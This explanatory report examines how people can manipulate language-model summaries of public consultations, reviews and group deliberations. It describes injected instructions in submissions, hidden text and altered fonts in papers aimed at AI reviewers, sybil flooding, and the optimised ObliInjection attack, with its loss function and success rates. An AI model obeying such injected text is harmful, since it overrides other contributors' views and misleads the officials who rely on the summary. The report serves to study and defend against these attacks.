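# Manipulating AI Summaries of Many People's Submissions: Attacks, Guarantees and Tests

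## How language models condense many submissions

Governments, online shops and deliberation projects collect more text from the public than their staff can read closely, and many now use large language models to condense it. A submission is one text from one contributor, such as a comment on a proposed rule, a product review or an opinion. An aggregator is a system that uses a language model to turn many submissions into one output, and its pipeline is the ordered series of steps from intake to final text. The output may be a list of themes with counts, a summary, or a consensus statement, which is a text that a model writes to express what a group can jointly endorse. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system for group deliberation, produces consensus statements. Since almost anyone can contribute, almost anyone can try to steer the output, and how much a single contributor can change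 it depends a good deal on how the pipeline divides up the work.

In February 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the water sector of England and Wales for the government, invited answers to 73 questions. It received 50,114 responses. According to the government's press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, an in-house tool named Consult sorted over 50,000 of them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then needed 22 hours to check the results. The Independent Water Commission (2025) gives a more qualified account. Most responses came through four organised campaigns, and the Commission considered two of these separately because their texts did not follow the questionnaire. Its policy experts also individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities.

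In response to one open question, 361 people explained a priority that the Commission had not listed. Nationalisation came up in 19% of their answers, safe and clean water in 16%, climate resilience in 11%, holistic water management in 10%, and regulation and accountability in 9%. These rounded percentages put fourth and fifth place between one and six answers apart, so a ranking like this can depend on very few people.

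### The steps of Consult

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), builds Consult. In May 2025 DSIT published a transparency record that describes the tool as a chain of six tasks, each of which calls a language model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each task, the software loads a template with instructions, inserts the texts, and splits them into batches if they are too long for one prompt (the text that a model receives at once). The team has released the underlying code as a package called ThemeFinder. Its *API reference* lists the default batch sizes, though a live consultation may use different ones.

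In the first step, question expansion, the model rewrites the short consultation question as a longer, self-contained one, typically with context from a summary of the consultation's aims. Contributors cannot affect this step because no submission has entered the pipeline yet.

In sentiment analysis, the model labels each free-text answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. As DSIT describes the step, each answer's label depends only on that answer. The label affects more than the count of supporters and opponents, because Consult also uses it to batch answers for the next step. An opponent who opens with several sentences of warm praise may therefore be batched with supporters.

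Topic generation is the first step in which the model processes submissions together. It receives a batch of answers and lists their topics. ThemeFinder puts 50 answers in each prompt by default, so 1,000 answers make about 20 batches. A submission shares its batch with 49 others. It can add a new topic to that batch's list, influence the wording of a topic that others raised, or displace a topic, but it cannot affect the lists from the other 19 batches. Twenty submissions from the same person, scattered at random, would land in about 13 of the 20 batches. The package fills batches in file order unless the user specifies a grouping, so fifty texts adjacent in the file could make up nearly all of one batch.

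Topic condensation then merges the lists from all batches into a much shorter master list. The model's input is now the topics rather than the submissions, so a contributor's text reaches this step only as far as the model has carried it into a topic's name or description. This makes it hard to pass anything long or odd down the pipeline, but whatever gets through can affect the analysis of the whole question, because the master list governs that analysis. ThemeFinder feeds in up to 75 topics at a time and repeats the merging while more than 30 remain. A topic that only one person raised may be merged into a broader one, but it may also survive, because the code for this step applies no numerical threshold of support.

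During topic refinement, the model rewrites the surviving topics in neutral, standard wording. DSIT's examples, from an imagined consultation on advertising unhealthy food, include "freedom of choice" and "descriptive food labelling". If the model follows the template, a topic with loaded wording should lose its slant but stay on the list.

Together, these steps are called theme generation, and they produce a list of themes from the submissions. People review the list before Consult uses it. In the procedure that *Consult Evaluation* (2025) sets out for a consultation on disability benefits, the policy team goes through a long list of generated themes and adds, edits or removes entries. A team that knows the subject will probably notice a bizarre theme, but a missing one is harder to notice because the reviewers have to know of it already or come across it in the submissions.

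Topic mapping, or theme mapping, assigns each submission to the themes it expresses. The model rereads the original answers with the approved list of themes in its prompt, gives each answer any number of themes, including none, and adds a reason. If it labels correctly, one submission adds at most one to the count of each theme. But ThemeFinder by default puts 20 submissions into one mapping prompt, so each submission's text is in the prompt when the model labels the other 19. The software checks that every submission comes back under its own identifier, which detects missing answers but not wrong labels.

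Civil servants see the results on a dashboard, which shows how often each theme appears and the original answers behind it. They can edit any of the output, and they write the consultation report themselves.

The design is still changing. The main sequence in the current code has no sentiment step, and it ends with a search for answers that contain specific examples, data or detailed reasoning. Contributors could therefore also try to have their answers picked out as strong evidence. The package's public description, *ThemeFinder*, still lists sentiment analysis and advises against critical uses for now. As of September 2026, the government page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* said that Consult was being tested on a small number of live consultations, with a wider roll-out planned for 2027.

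### Voting models and single prompts

The UK's Department for Transport runs around 55 consultations a year. It has built its own aggregator, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a pipeline with the same two halves as Consult's, but with more repetition in each.

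For theme generation, CAT makes several separate passes over the same submissions, as if several analysts were working independently. Each pass shuffles the submissions, so that none benefits from always coming first, and then divides them into batches. Further model calls merge the resulting lists. Shuffling also changes which submissions are batched together, an effect the department does not discuss. Each pass gives a topic another chance to get onto a list, but a topic that appears in only one pass can still be lost when its list is merged with those from all the other passes.

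CAT also searches for rare themes, which the department calls golden insights. These are points that matter for policy but that perhaps only a few respondents have made. The feature helps an expert with an unusual and correct observation, but it also helps anyone else with an unusual observation, because a point no longer needs wide support to appear in the output.

Human reviewers then read a random sample of submissions to find themes that the models missed, and correct the list of themes. For 5,000 submissions and 15 true themes, with each theme in at least 5% of submissions and no more than five themes in any one submission, the department's sample-size calculator recommends a first sample of 120. That should give about 95% confidence that every main theme appears at least once. Any particular submission has a 2.4% chance of being in that sample, so reviewers will usually not see a hostile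 text if there is only one.

The clearest difference from Consult is in theme mapping, where several models label each submission and a theme counts only if a majority assign it. To change a label, a text has to mislead more than half of the models. The more the models' errors differ, the harder this is than misleading a single model. CAT v1.0 uses only Google's Gemini models, and they all read the same submission, so a passage that misleads one may well mislead the rest. The department adopted voting to improve accuracy and reduce bias, and its comparisons with human analysts used ordinary submissions.

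In the simplest design, somebody puts all the texts into one prompt and asks for the themes. The *HDRL Staff Strategy Meeting Report* (2026) describes a small example, in which the meeting's organisers gave ChatGPT all the participants' topic ideas, with descriptions, and asked for thematic groups. They checked the answer, split one group that was too large, removed overlaps, and then assigned the ideas to themes. Staff at the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) considered a similar approach for public consultations. LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* lists the drawbacks they met when they pasted responses into a chatbot. Large consultations did not fit into one query, the chatbot assigned themes inconsistently across queries, and some responses went missing from the analysis.

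Length has since become less of an obstacle. Some models accept a million tokens (the word fragments in which they process text), and 1,000 comments of 100 words each come to roughly 130,000 tokens. But when every submission is in a single prompt, any one of them can affect the whole output, including which themes appear, how the model words them, and how many people seem to hold each view. There is also no intermediate list for anyone to inspect. A staged pipeline limits which parts of the process a submission can affect directly, but the model that reads each batch still has the same weaknesses.

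### Instructions and data in one stream

DSIT describes Consult as inserting submissions into a template of instructions. The problem arises because the model receives both as one sequence of tokens and computes each next piece of output from the whole sequence. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A database, for instance, can receive a query and a customer's name through separate inputs, so that it treats the name as data even if someone has typed a command there. A language model has no separate input with that guarantee. Developers can put the submissions between tags, tell the model that everything between the tags is material for analysis, and train it to give some parts of a prompt more authority than others. These measures rely on learned behaviour, so they make the model more likely to treat submissions as material for analysis but do not guarantee that it will.

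Prompt injection is text that somebody places in the data a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Consultations are an awkward case because honest submissions are also full of commands, such as "Scrap this plan", "please record my objection" and "do not forget rural areas", and a good summary reports them. A sentence that orders the summariser to leave out every other objection is also an imperative. The two kinds of command differ in whom the writer addresses and in whether the model reports the command or acts on it.

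A fixed output format gives partial protection. If the mapping step has to return theme identifiers, an injected sentence cannot make it return an advertisement, but may still make it return the wrong identifiers. The Department for Transport says its team is running adversarial exercises on CAT, including scenarios in which malicious survey responses are written to influence the analysis. DSIT's May 2025 list of risks for Consult covers biased models, opaque reasoning, specialist vocabulary and legal questions about whether officials have properly considered every response, but it does not include prompt injection.

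### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

Security researchers use the term threat model for a statement of an attacker's powers, knowledge and aims. Here the aggregator receives *n* submissions and the attacker controls *k* of them. If *f* stands for the pipeline, *h* for the submissions of other people and *a* for those of the attacker, the output is

*f*(*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ₋ₖ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ).

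The attacker chooses only the *a*'s and cannot change other people's texts, the instructions, the code or the model. An ordinary contributor with one comment is the case *k* = 1. The share *k*/*n* is a poor guide to influence, because the number of submissions considered together changes from step to step. One submission in 1,000 is 0.1% of the whole, but at ThemeFinder's default settings it is 2% of the submissions in a topic-generation prompt and 5% of those in a mapping prompt.

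The attacker may or may not know which model the aggregator uses and what the other submissions contain. Consult's code and prompts are public, and DSIT has named the model in its record, so a determined contributor could run a copy of the pipeline on invented submissions and revise a text until it had the desired effect. Publishing these details also allows independent scrutiny, and a public body could hardly count on keeping them secret for long. The other submissions are sometimes harder to get. Product reviews are public, and some American agencies post comments during the comment period, but a government may release survey answers only after the survey closes, if at all. An attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack against it is called an adaptive attacker.

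As for aims, there are four, and they look different depending on what the aggregator produces.

| Aim | In a list of themes with counts | In a summary or consensus statement |
|---|---|---|
| Promote a view | Its theme appears or climbs in the ranking | The text leans towards it or presents it as widely held |
| Erase a view | Its theme is missing, or a vaguer theme absorbs it | The text passes over it |
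| Divert the output | A theme's name or description carries an unrelated message | The text turns to another subject, such as a product |
| Make the output useless | Themes are too vague to act on, or the list is empty | The text is garbled, or the model refuses to write it |

An official who finds an advertisement in a summary will know that something has gone wrong, but a summary distorted by promotion or erasure looks normal. Someone would have to check it against the submissions to discover the distortion.

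An attacker can pursue any of these aims through three channels: instructions, content and number. Suppose a city proposes to close its main shopping street to cars, its docket (the official file of comments) ends up with 1,000 comments, and one opponent wants the summary to show the council a hostile public. To use instructions, the opponent adds a line to one comment telling any AI system that reads it to report that most residents reject the closure. To use content, the opponent cites an invented fire-brigade study in which ambulances lose four minutes on every call, hoping the model will list emergency access as a leading concern. To use number, the opponent sends 150 differently worded comments about lost trade under invented names, so that a concern shared by 100 of the 850 genuine commenters appears in 250 of the 1,000 comments.

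The 150 comments are an example of flooding, or sending many submissions so that a view looks more common than it is. Computer scientists call their invented authors sybils, meaning false identities controlled by one actor. An organised campaign can look much the same on the docket, even though each comment comes from a real person.

A contributor can combine the channels, but each exploits a different weakness. The injected line works only if the model follows it, and a clerk who read it probably wouldn't change the tally because of it. The invented study could fool the clerk too. The 150 comments would raise the count for lost trade even if the model labelled each one correctly, and to catch them the city would need to know something about who sent them.

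## Instructions written into a submission

Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, tested what happens when one member of a small group submits an injected instruction instead of an opinion. The group's consensus statement often changed direction, especially when opinion was evenly split. But the experiment had no control in which the same person submitted a sincere opinion, which can itself change the correct consensus when the group is almost evenly split.

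### One attack in a group of five

The opinions come from the 2023 British experiment behind the Habermas Machine, in which groups of about five people wrote down their views on a policy question and a language model drafted statements for them. The data contain 462 prompts, each with one question and three to six opinions, from 1,034 participants. Gudiño and colleagues kept the 301 questions that begin with "Should", because these have a yes-or-no answer, and dropped questions about trade-offs, such as more schools or more hospitals. They ran the attacks on groups that had discussed 62 of these questions and used the other 239 to train a defence (discussed below with other filtering methods). The data include about 20 random orderings of each group's opinions, which reduce the effect of a text's position in the prompt.

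The paper classifies attacks along four dimensions:

- **Reader.** People can read some attacks, while others look like scrambled code and work only on the model. The experiment uses only readable ones.
- **Opening.** An "ignore" attack tells the model to drop its task and take on a new one. A "completion" attack starts with a fake finished answer, so that the original task looks done, and then sets a new one.
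- **Direction.** The text supports the policy or criticises it.
- **Rhetorical strategy.** The text uses an emotional appeal, a false authority, invented statistics, a blunt order, or a claim that agreement is impossible.

The researchers wrote eight texts for each of the five rhetorical strategies and tested four of each, or 20 in total. Each text had an "ignore" and a "completion" version and, where the wording allowed it, a supporting and a critical version, for 2 × 2 × 20 = 80 variants. The strategies overlap more than their names imply, because the texts for all five also contain instructions on what the model should conclude, and many contain instructions to disregard the other participants.

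Three small models then wrote consensus statements with and without the attack: Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, and Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model. LLaMA and Apertus each have about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while the model in the original British experiment had 70 billion.

### Net position and agreement rate

To see whether an attack changed the result, the researchers needed to know which way the group leaned and which way the statement leaned. They trained a small classifier to label a text as against the policy (−1), unclear (0) or for it (+1). The net position of a group of *n* people is the average of their labels:

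net position = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

If three people are against, one is for and one is unclear, the net position is (−1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = −0.4. The sign shows which side is ahead, and the size shows by how much.

The same classifier labels the consensus statements. The agreement rate is the share of statements from attacked prompts that get the same label as the statement from the corresponding original prompt.

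The researchers kept only pairs in which the original statement matched the sign of the net position, so that they would not blame an attack for a model's ordinary mistakes. This filter excluded most pairs. Even without an attack, 63% of LLaMA's statements, 60% of Apertus's, and 56% of both GPT-4.1 Nano's and the Habermas Machine's failed to match.

The rule behind these high failure rates is strict. A group split three to two has a net position of 0.2 or −0.2, so the rule requires a statement that takes a side. A mediator might instead write a text with conditions that both camps could accept, and the classifier might well label it unclear. Part of the mismatch therefore reflects different ideas of what a consensus statement is for. The attack results cover only the minority of cases in which the model's statement already took the side the rule required.

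The classifier also adds uncertainty. It matched GPT-4o's labels for 98% of 600 opinions it had not seen in training, but the paper reports no such check for consensus statements, which tend to be more hedged than individual opinions.

### Which attacks changed the statement

With all three models, agreement rates fell sharply around a net position of zero. Elsewhere, attacks did the most damage when they opposed the group's view, so critical texts worked best on groups that favoured the policy and supporting texts worked best on groups that opposed it.

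*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the paper's first author, reports a newer version of the experiment with seven small models and 35,521 pairs. This version replaces the net position with a majority rule. Roughly, a group counts as for or against a policy if at least half its members take that side and fewer take the other, and otherwise as unclear. Supporting attacks turned 79.2% of unclear statements and 58% of opposing statements into agreement. Critical attacks turned 49.2% of unclear statements and 35.3% of agreeing statements into disagreement. The pairs are all variations on the same 62 questions, so the sample is smaller than their number suggests.

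Blunt orders and claims that agreement is impossible changed the direction more often than emotional appeals, false authorities or invented statistics. Gudiño and colleagues conclude that rational-sounding arguments work better than emotional ones. A simpler explanation may be that the orders and impossibility claims consist almost entirely of commands to the model, while the other texts put a politer command after several lines of pleading or figures. Gudiño-Rosero moves towards this view, attributing the pattern to the blurred line between participants' text and the system's own directives. The original paper's confidence intervals for the five strategies are also wide. None of the texts relies on persuasion alone, so the comparison cannot show that persuasion alone would fail.

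The scoring can miss successful attacks that use impossibility claims. These claims push the model towards an unclear statement, so in an evenly split group a fully successful attack doesn't change the label, and the pair counts as unaffected.

Statements on education and the environment also changed more easily than those on infrastructure or public spending. The researchers then had a model infer the positions of 15 UK parties from their 2024 manifestos. Attacks that favoured the positions of the Conservatives or Reform UK worked better than attacks that favoured those of the Greens or the Scottish and Welsh nationalists, with a similar gap in nearly all seven models. The gap may come from the choice of questions rather than from a political leaning in the models. The manifestos do not address many of the questions, so each party's figure is based on a different set, and some questions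 may be easier to manipulate.

### The missing control

Each attack replaces an honest opinion, and most of the attack texts also take a side on the policy. Suppose the participant had instead written a sincere argument for the policy. Replacing one opponent with one supporter moves the net position by 2/*n*, or 0.4 in a group of five. The group in the example above would move from −0.4 to 0, and the right answer under the paper's own rule would become "unclear". A model that reported this correctly would lower the agreement rate.

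The table shows how often this would happen in groups of five if a sincere supporter replaced one member at random.

| Original opinions | Net position | Right answer | Replacements that change the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against | −1 | Against | 0 of 5 |
| 4 against, 1 for | −0.6 | Against | 0 of 5 |
| 3 against, 1 for, 1 unclear | −0.4 | Against | 3 of 5 |
| 3 against, 2 for | −0.2 | Against | 3 of 5 |
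| 2 against, 2 for, 1 unclear | 0 | Unclear | 3 of 5 |

Even without an injection, a perfect summariser would have an agreement rate of only 40% in the last three rows. Correct summaries would therefore produce some of the dip around zero, which is the paper's main finding. A model that ignored the attack completely could still give a different answer, because the original opinion is no longer in the submission. For example, removing an opponent from the group in the last row leaves two supporters and one opponent.

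Neither the paper, its appendices nor the thesis chapter describes a run with sincere replacements, though the thesis does recount the majority without the attacker when it tests its defence. The paper also does not make clear which opinion each attack replaced. One sentence could mean that supporting attacks replace opinions already in favour, which would remove much of the problem, but the procedure is described only as overwriting one of the texts with the attack.

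Some of the changes may also be due to chance. A language model can write different statements from the same prompt, and the filter fixes the unattacked baseline at 100%. A second run without an attack would show how often the label changes anyway.

The results for lopsided groups are more convincing. In a group of five at −0.6 or beyond, no single sincere opinion can change the right answer. The thesis's finding that 58% of opposing statements turned into agreement is also hard to explain by sincere opinions alone. Replacing an opponent with a sincere supporter reverses the majority in a three-to-two group, but not in a four-to-one group. Even if every group had been split three to two, random replacements would have reversed only 60% of them. The 79.2% figure for unclear statements is weaker evidence, since sincere replacements would produce the same change 60% of the time in a group with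 two on each side and one undecided. So an instruction can probably override a clear majority in these small models. How much it adds to a sincere opinion is unknown for divided groups, where the paper finds the greatest danger.

Direction is also a coarse measure. A statement that still opposes the policy keeps its label even if it now omits the minority's reasons or repeats an invented statistic. An attack meant to produce support counts as a change if it turns a clear yes into an unclear answer, even though that result is worse for the attacker. The agreement rate therefore does not measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted.

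The setting also limits the conclusions. One text in five is a far larger share than one in 50, the default number in a ThemeFinder topic-generation prompt. All the models were small and cheap, and research on peer review suggests that the choice of model matters greatly.

### Hidden text in research papers

Some researchers have already tried prompt injection in their scientific papers. In 2025 *Nature* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their manuscripts telling any AI reviewer to be positive. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) describes an earlier survey that found many such papers, and notes that some commentators regard the practice as self-defence against reviewers who hand their reviewing to a chatbot. *When AI reviews science* (2026), a review article, also treats prompt injection as an attack that people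 have used on real review systems. These reports do not show how many papers got a better review as a result.

The simplest way to hide an instruction is to print it in white on a white page or in a tiny font. Software that extracts text from a PDF usually ignores colour and size, so the model receives the instruction as ordinary text. A job applicant could do the same in a CV. Keuper tested several tools on white and tiny text. ChatGPT's website and two programs that read the PDF's underlying text passed both on to the model. Google's Gemini website and a tool that worked from an image of the page did not.

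A subtler method is to alter a PDF's font. Each character in a PDF has a code, and the font determines which shape appears for that code. An attacker can change the shapes so that a person sees a copyright notice while the codes spell out an instruction. The instruction isn't visible on the page, but copying and pasting the notice would reveal it.

For a consultation, the risk depends on how people submit their answers. A plain text box has no colours or fonts, so an official who reads the answer will see the same text the model receives, apart from any invisible characters. Uploaded PDFs and Word files allow all of these tricks, so an official who opens the original file to check a strange summary may see nothing wrong in the file.

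### Why estimates of the effect differ

Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024. The injected text was two short sentences that either praised the paper and asked for high scores or criticised it and asked for low ones. With no injection, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave 54% of the papers a score on the accepting side of the scale. The share rose to 100% with the favourable text and fell to zero with the hostile text. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was 94% with no injection, 100% with the favourable text and zero with the hostile text. The hostile text is the better test of influence here because several models gave nearly every paper an accepting score without any injection, which left the favourable text little room to raise the share. Human reviewers gave accepting scores 43% of the time.

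Three of the ten models hardly reacted to the injections. DeepSeek R1, for example, accepted 6% of papers without an injection and 5% with either version. But in more than half of their reviews, these three models also gave scores that are not on the conference's scale. They followed all instructions poorly, including the reviewer's, so their resistance is of little practical use.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, also used GPT-5-mini and found a much smaller effect. They used a doctored font to insert a widely reported instruction, which asks for a positive review without criticism, into 1,441 papers. The average score rose from 6.86 to 7.21, equivalent to about 18 in every 100 papers moving from a 6 to an 8. The lists of strengths and weaknesses barely changed.

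Since the model was the same, the explanation must lie in the set-up, which differed in at least four ways:

- **Wording.** Keuper's text asked for high scores, while Zhu and colleagues' main instruction did not mention scores. When they embedded a different instruction that demanded full marks, GPT-5-mini gave 10 out of 10 in 30% of cases, a score it had never given before.
- **Position.** Keuper put the text in front of the paper in the user's message, where the model could take it for the reviewer's own words. An author who hides a line above the title would get much the same result, but a line further down would look more like part of the paper.
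- **The reviewer's prompt.** Zhu and colleagues told the model to be critical and gave it a sample paper for each score to compare against. Keuper described the conference as highly selective but supplied no samples.
- **Measure.** Keuper counted papers that crossed the line for acceptance, so a rise from 5 to 6 could change the result completely. An average hides such crossings.

Zhu and colleagues tested position on its own and found that it made little difference. With the instruction on the first page, 62.7% of papers scored 8, compared with 59.2% when it was in the middle. They also varied the reviewer's prompt, but only without an attack, so it remains unclear how much each factor contributed to the gap between the two studies. The reviewer's prompt can have a large effect, however. When they told GPT-5-mini to act as the harshest member of the committee, the share of ICLR papers that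 scored 8 fell from 50% to 7%. The average score fell by roughly one point, nearly three times as much as the general injection changed it.

*Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) found effects of intermediate size. The most effective fixed text for each of five models raised the average score by about 1.5 to 3.5 points, and different texts worked best on different models. Attacks refined over several rounds pushed every model except GPT-5 close to a perfect 10. An attacker who can test attacks on the target model therefore has a considerable advantage over one who copies a line from a news report.

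### Newer models and new rules

In May 2026, much the same team as in the 0.35-point study published a broader comparison, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). They gave 12 models 898 papers from three conferences, with one general instruction in a doctored font at the start of each. Among papers that scored below 8 without the attack, the injection raised between 63% and 69% of them to 8 or higher with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, depending on the conference. The range was 0.3% to 4.9% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 7% to 8% with GPT-5-mini. The GPT-5-mini result fits the small effect in the team's earlier study better than Keuper's total reversal.

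Part of this gap between models arises because GPT-5.4 gave most papers low marks, so their scores had to rise further to reach 8. But the gap remains if any rise counts, since the attack raised about 74% of scores with Gemini 3 Flash and 7% to 13% with GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Flash resisted the attack no better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. These results matter for the Department for Transport's tool CAT, which uses only Gemini models, though not necessarily these versions.

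GPT-5.4's result is encouraging, but it concerns a single, well-known instruction that developers have had plenty of time to train against. Li and colleagues tried variations only on Gemini 3 Flash, where wording made the largest difference but position also mattered. A line at the bottom of the paper raised 91% of the scores, more than a line anywhere else. In the team's earlier study of GPT-5-mini, an instruction on the first page had worked slightly better than one on the last. A pipeline that inspects only the opening of each document would therefore miss some of the most effective attacks.

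According to Li and colleagues, the machine-learning conference ICLR classes hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct in its 2026 policy. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has adopted a two-part policy for 2026 that permits reviewers to use language models that protect the confidentiality of the papers. Conferences can enforce such rules because they know who their authors are and can reject their work. A government can hardly punish an anonymous member of the public for an odd sentence in a consultation response, and would struggle to tell a deliberate attack from a joke or a line copied from a campaign website.

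### Judging one document and combining many

Success rates for attacks on AI peer review do not carry over directly to summaries of many people's submissions. An AI reviewer judges one paper, and almost everything in its prompt comes from the author who wants a good score. That author only has to raise the model's rating of their own text. In an aggregator, the attacker has to change how the model treats other people's texts, which are in the same prompt and may contradict the attack. Several attackers may also want opposite things, but the research described here always tests one attacker at a time.

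They are more relevant to some steps of a pipeline than to others. Consult's sentiment analysis is much like reviewing one paper, since an injected line could change only the label of its own submission. Topic generation is closer to the experiment with British opinion groups. Theme mapping is in between, because each answer receives its own labels, but an instruction in one answer could ask the model to label the other answers in the prompt differently.

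An injection also has to reach the model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hid text in the conclusions of rejected papers. One of the review systems usually cuts a paper off before the conclusion, so they had to add the text directly to that model's input. Splitting the work into stages could protect a pipeline in a similar way, because later steps such as Consult's topic condensation do not receive the submissions themselves.

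A successful attack in peer review benefits one paper, and an editor can check a glowing AI review against the paper or other reviewers' reports. If the attack is on an aggregator, it can change what officials learn about everyone who responded, and officials have no equally quick way to check the result.

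## One optimised submission among a hundred

In the experiments with British opinion groups, the attacker wrote one text in five. Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) showed in *ObliInjection* that an attack can also work when the attacker writes only about one in a hundred. They used a computer search to tune a single product review, mixed it at random into about a hundred others, and got seven open models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to output a sentence of the attacker's choice in 99% of trials. The method needs access to the inner workings of at least one model, and the evidence that such texts work on the newest closed models is much weaker.

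### What the attacker does not know

Someone who posts a review does not know which other reviews the prompt will include, how many, or in what order. The instructions to the model may be secret too. Many earlier injections rely on the command coming last, but here sixty honest reviews may follow it.

Wang and colleagues let the attacker know only the general task and some public facts, such as the product's name and category. A language model invents the rest, writing a stand-in for the operator's instruction and a set of stand-in reviews in varied lengths and tones. The attacker then searches for the text *a* that makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

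*L*(*a*) = E [ −log *P*( *y* | *q*, π(*S* ∪ {*a*}) ) ]

- *y* is the output the attacker wants, such as a one-sentence verdict on the product.
- *q* is the stand-in instruction.
- *S* is a random selection of stand-in texts, and *S* ∪ {*a*} is that selection plus the attacker's text.
- π puts all these texts in a random order.
- *P* is the probability that the model writes exactly *y* after reading *q* and the texts in that order. It is the product of the probabilities of *y*'s tokens, each given the tokens before it.
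- −log turns the probability into a penalty, which is zero if *y* is certain and grows without limit as *y* becomes impossible.
- E is the average over random selections *S* and random orderings π. The researchers estimate it from samples.

The logarithm makes the average useful to the attacker because it heavily penalises the few positions where a text works badly. Suppose one text gives *y* a probability of 0.9 wherever it lands, and a second gives *y* a probability of 0.999 in 90 of 100 positions but only 0.001 in the other ten. Both produce *y* about 90% of the time, but the first has a loss of about 0.11 and the second about 0.69. A search for the smallest loss therefore favours texts with no weak position. Since *S* changes too, the search also favours texts that work among many different neighbours, for the same reason.

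### Results on open models

The experiment covered three tasks: summarising 100 Amazon reviews of a product, summarising six news articles about an event, and answering a question from ten Wikipedia passages. In each case the attacker controlled one text. The twelve models were seven ordinary open models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three versions of Llama 3 specially trained to resist injection. The attack still succeeded against the specially trained versions in more than half of the trials.

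For each open model, the researchers usually optimised one text for ten products, events or questions at once and tested it in 50 random orderings of each. They counted an attack on the reviews as successful if the output contained the word "useless". This test is crude, but in 93.1% of the outputs containing that word, the whole output was the attacker's sentence, and the rest differed from it only in formatting.

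The table gives average success rates over the seven ordinary open models, in per cent.

| Attack | Reviews (1 text in 100) | News (1 in 6) | Passages (1 in 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Attack (readable commands) | 5.9 | 22.2 | 26.9 |
| Neural Exec (earlier optimised attack) | 7.1 | 36.5 | 20.5 |
| JudgeDeceiver (earlier optimised attack) | 56.8 | 40.1 | 48.5 |
| ObliInjection with a standard search method | 28.0 | 61.5 | 55.7 |
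| ObliInjection fitted to one fixed ordering | 90.8 | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| ObliInjection in full | 99.0 | 98.7 | 99.6 |

Wang and colleagues introduce their attack with a starker comparison, in which Neural Exec succeeds in 7.0% of trials and JudgeDeceiver in 0.2%. Those figures are for one model, Llama 4 Scout. JudgeDeceiver did far better on most of the other models and succeeded in 99.2% of trials on Qwen 2.5.

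The fifth row is the most relevant to whether a random order offers protection. The search used one fixed ordering, yet the resulting text still worked in about nine out of ten random orderings. Most of the gain over earlier attacks therefore seems to come from a better search method. Averaging over orderings closes the remaining gap, which is wide for some models. On reviews, it raised success against Mistral 7B from 64% to 99%.

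The texts also worked on the 90 products, events or questions that the search had not used, with average success between 96% and 98%. The stand-in reviews differed clearly from the real ones in length and content, but this had little effect. The stand-in instruction mattered more, since success on reviews fell to about 89% when the researchers used a shorter, less detailed one. Keeping the real instruction secret would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker never had it. Fitting a text to ten products took less than four hours on one data-centre processor for every open model except Llama 4 Scout.

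### Why more honest text helps so little

If a summary followed the group's net position, replacing one review in a hundred could move it by at most 0.02. A language model instead computes a relevance score for every token in the prompt at each step and turns the scores into weights with an exponential function, so one token with a very high score can outweigh thousands of others.

The hundred reviews average about 40 tokens each, or 4,000 in all. In a simplified case where every honest token has a score of 0 and one of the attacker's tokens has a score of *s*, the attacker's share of the weight is *e*ˢ / (*e*ˢ + 4,000). This share reaches one half when *s* is about 8.3, or about 9.0 if there are twice as many honest reviews. Real models repeat this calculation many times in many layers, with widely varying scores, but the example shows how a small increase in the attacker's score can cancel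 a large increase in honest text.

Measurements on real models are consistent with this. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) examined successful attacks on systems that answer questions from retrieved passages, and found that a few tokens in the attacker's passage received unusually high weight. In one example with Llama 2, these tokens received more weight than many of the honest passages did in total. The attacker's text can also change how the model processes the texts after it, because the standard design lets each text influence the model's internal representation of later ones, as *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) explains. An honest review later in the prompt may then no longer contribute what it would have alone.

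ObliInjection also comes close to a direct test of dilution. For reviews, the search used sets of ten texts and the final test used sets of a hundred, where the attack still succeeded 99% of the time. No comparable experiment added honest reviews step by step until the attack failed, so it is unknown how many it would take, or whether any number would be enough.

Four thousand tokens is also fairly short, about the length of a magazine article. *FlashRT* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested longer inputs, including government reports that averaged 8,734 words. A readable injection in the middle of a report took over Llama 3.1 8B's output in 6% of cases, and an optimised one did so in every case. The paper also tested one optimised text placed before 100 retrieved passages, which succeeded in 84% to 100% of cases on seven open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The attacker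 had an easier job than in ObliInjection because they knew both the surrounding text and the injection's position.

A large number of honest submissions does weaken cruder attacks. Readable commands succeeded in only 5.9% of trials with a hundred reviews, though the other tasks differ in more than the number of texts, so the number alone may not explain the low rate. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), the attacker planted five false documents, and beyond a certain point the attack succeeded less often as the system read more honest ones. False statements have to compete with true ones as evidence, but if the model obeys a planted instruction, the true statements no longer affect the result.

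The number of submissions to a consultation therefore matters less than how the pipeline divides them. Batches like ThemeFinder's confine the direct effect of an attack to one list of topics, but the 49 other submissions in that batch may offer very little protection.

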